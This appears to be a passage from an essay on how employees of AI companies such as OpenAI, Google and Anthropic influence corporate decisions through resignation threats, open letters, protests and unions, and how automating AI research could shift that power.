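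Clearer evidence that shares can affect what employees say emerged in May 2024, when the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecast AI progress, left because he had lost confidence in the company's approach to safety. He refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the condition and released former staff from their promises.

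Kokotajlo's case shows that some employees will give up a lot of money for their beliefs. But the agreements had kept others quiet. Even if staff hold information that outside directors lack, a board can't learn it from people who would lose most of their savings by speaking. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks. Most signers had already left their companies, and all the current OpenAI employees who signed stayed anonymous.

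People who worry about safety may also be the first to leave. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He soon joined Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI a few years earlier. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the members who care most about an organization's failings can easily leave, the organization loses their criticism. If OpenAI had held a staff vote on safety in 2025, many of the people most likely to vote for caution would already have left.

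### Protests over military work

Employees have less money at stake when they protest against military contracts, because a single contract rarely changes the value of their shares much. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon use AI to analyze drone footage. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

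The protest succeeded without a vote or a union. Google had little to lose from giving up one contract, and it was competing hard for AI researchers who could easily find work elsewhere. But the employees won a promise that managers could withdraw, and in February 2025 Google removed the commitment on weapons from its principles. Requiring an employee vote to change those principles would have made withdrawal harder, but no company had been willing to grant one.

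By then, protesting at Google had become riskier. In April 2024, Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Google said they had disrupted its offices, but the protesters' organization said some had only been nearby. In a company with over 180,000 employees, 50 people were easy to replace. The threat to leave works when nearly everyone makes it, as at OpenAI, or when the people making it are very hard to replace.

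In May 2024 nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, signed a letter asking the laboratory to end its ties with military organizations and set up a new body to prevent military use of their technology. They made up around 5% of its staff. TIME reported that August that management had not met their demands. The signers had scarce skills, which gave the letter some weight, but most of their colleagues hadn't signed it.

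About 300 DeepMind employees in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union by April 2025, according to the Financial Times. Google's removal of its weapons pledge was among their reasons. A union could help by protecting members who organize and making a threat to stop work more believable than a list of names would.

British law limits what Google's staff could demand through a union. A union that wins recognition under the statutory procedure has the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Google could agree to discuss military contracts too, but the law would not require it to. A strike is lawful only if the union has balloted its members and the dispute concerns matters such as working conditions, so a strike solely over who buys the company's models could face a legal challenge. Staff could argue instead over what work they can be required to do, which is closer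 to an ordinary employment dispute, but this would be more likely to protect an engineer who refuses a project than to stop the project.

During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, hundreds of employees at its rivals Google and OpenAI signed an open letter backing Anthropic's two restrictions on military use. OpenAI still reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. It said the agreement contained similar limits, so the signers may have influenced the terms even though they didn't prevent the deal. But OpenAI also had commercial and legal reasons to want such limits, and executives had expressed the same concerns.

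These cases fit the idea that staff are readier to restrain a company when they have little to lose. They aren't a clean test, because people may object more strongly to weapons than to a model with uncertain risks. A better test would be a protest, just before a large sale of employee shares, demanding that the company delay a flagship model. Staff at a leading developer have not yet organized such a protest on the scale of the 2023 letter.

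### If AI does more of the research

The threat to leave gives employees influence only while their employer needs them. Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company hopes to rely less on employees for some of its most important work. Mowshowitz describes its core business plan as "closing the loop," meaning using AI to build better AI. The company already brings in an average of more than $6.6 million a year per employee.

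How automation affects staff power depends on which tasks remain. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers whose departure would delay its next model by a year. AI then takes over nine-tenths of their work, and the company keeps 100 of them. If AI or new recruits could learn the remaining tasks within a month, a mass resignation would delay the company by only a month, and managers could ignore all but the most popular demands. But if nobody else could do those tasks, work would stop without the 100 researchers, who would have as much power as the 1,000 had before.

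A group of 100 can agree on a demand more easily than a group of 1,000, but it is also cheaper to buy off. A bonus of $10 million each would cost $1 billion for 100 people and $10 billion for 1,000. Managers who need only a few researchers can also choose them for their loyalty, which would make the researchers less likely to revolt against the managers and more likely to revolt in support of them.

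If employees' threat to leave carried less weight, that could help a mission guardian. Had most of OpenAI's ability to do research in 2023 come from its models and computers rather than its staff, the board could have kept those and let Altman go. Cloud suppliers would still have had leverage over the company, and the board would have needed trusted people to run the systems. But a weaker threat to leave would also protect a reckless chief executive from the staff. The employees who made Google give up Project Maven would have had much less bargaining power if AI could have done their jobs.

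Fewer employees would also mean fewer people who might notice a danger and report it. If AI agents ran most experiments, directors might have to rely on records that managers keep and can restrict. A right for the board's own technical staff to inspect those records would then matter more than the right to hear from employees.

Employees can keep votes written into a company's charter even when the company no longer needs their work. Anthropic's Class E shares could therefore give employees influence after the threat to resign stops being effective, at least until the founders' special share expires. A board seat for an elected employee could last even longer, since it need not depend on the founders. Managers would keep some influence over either arrangement because they decide whom to hire and lay off.
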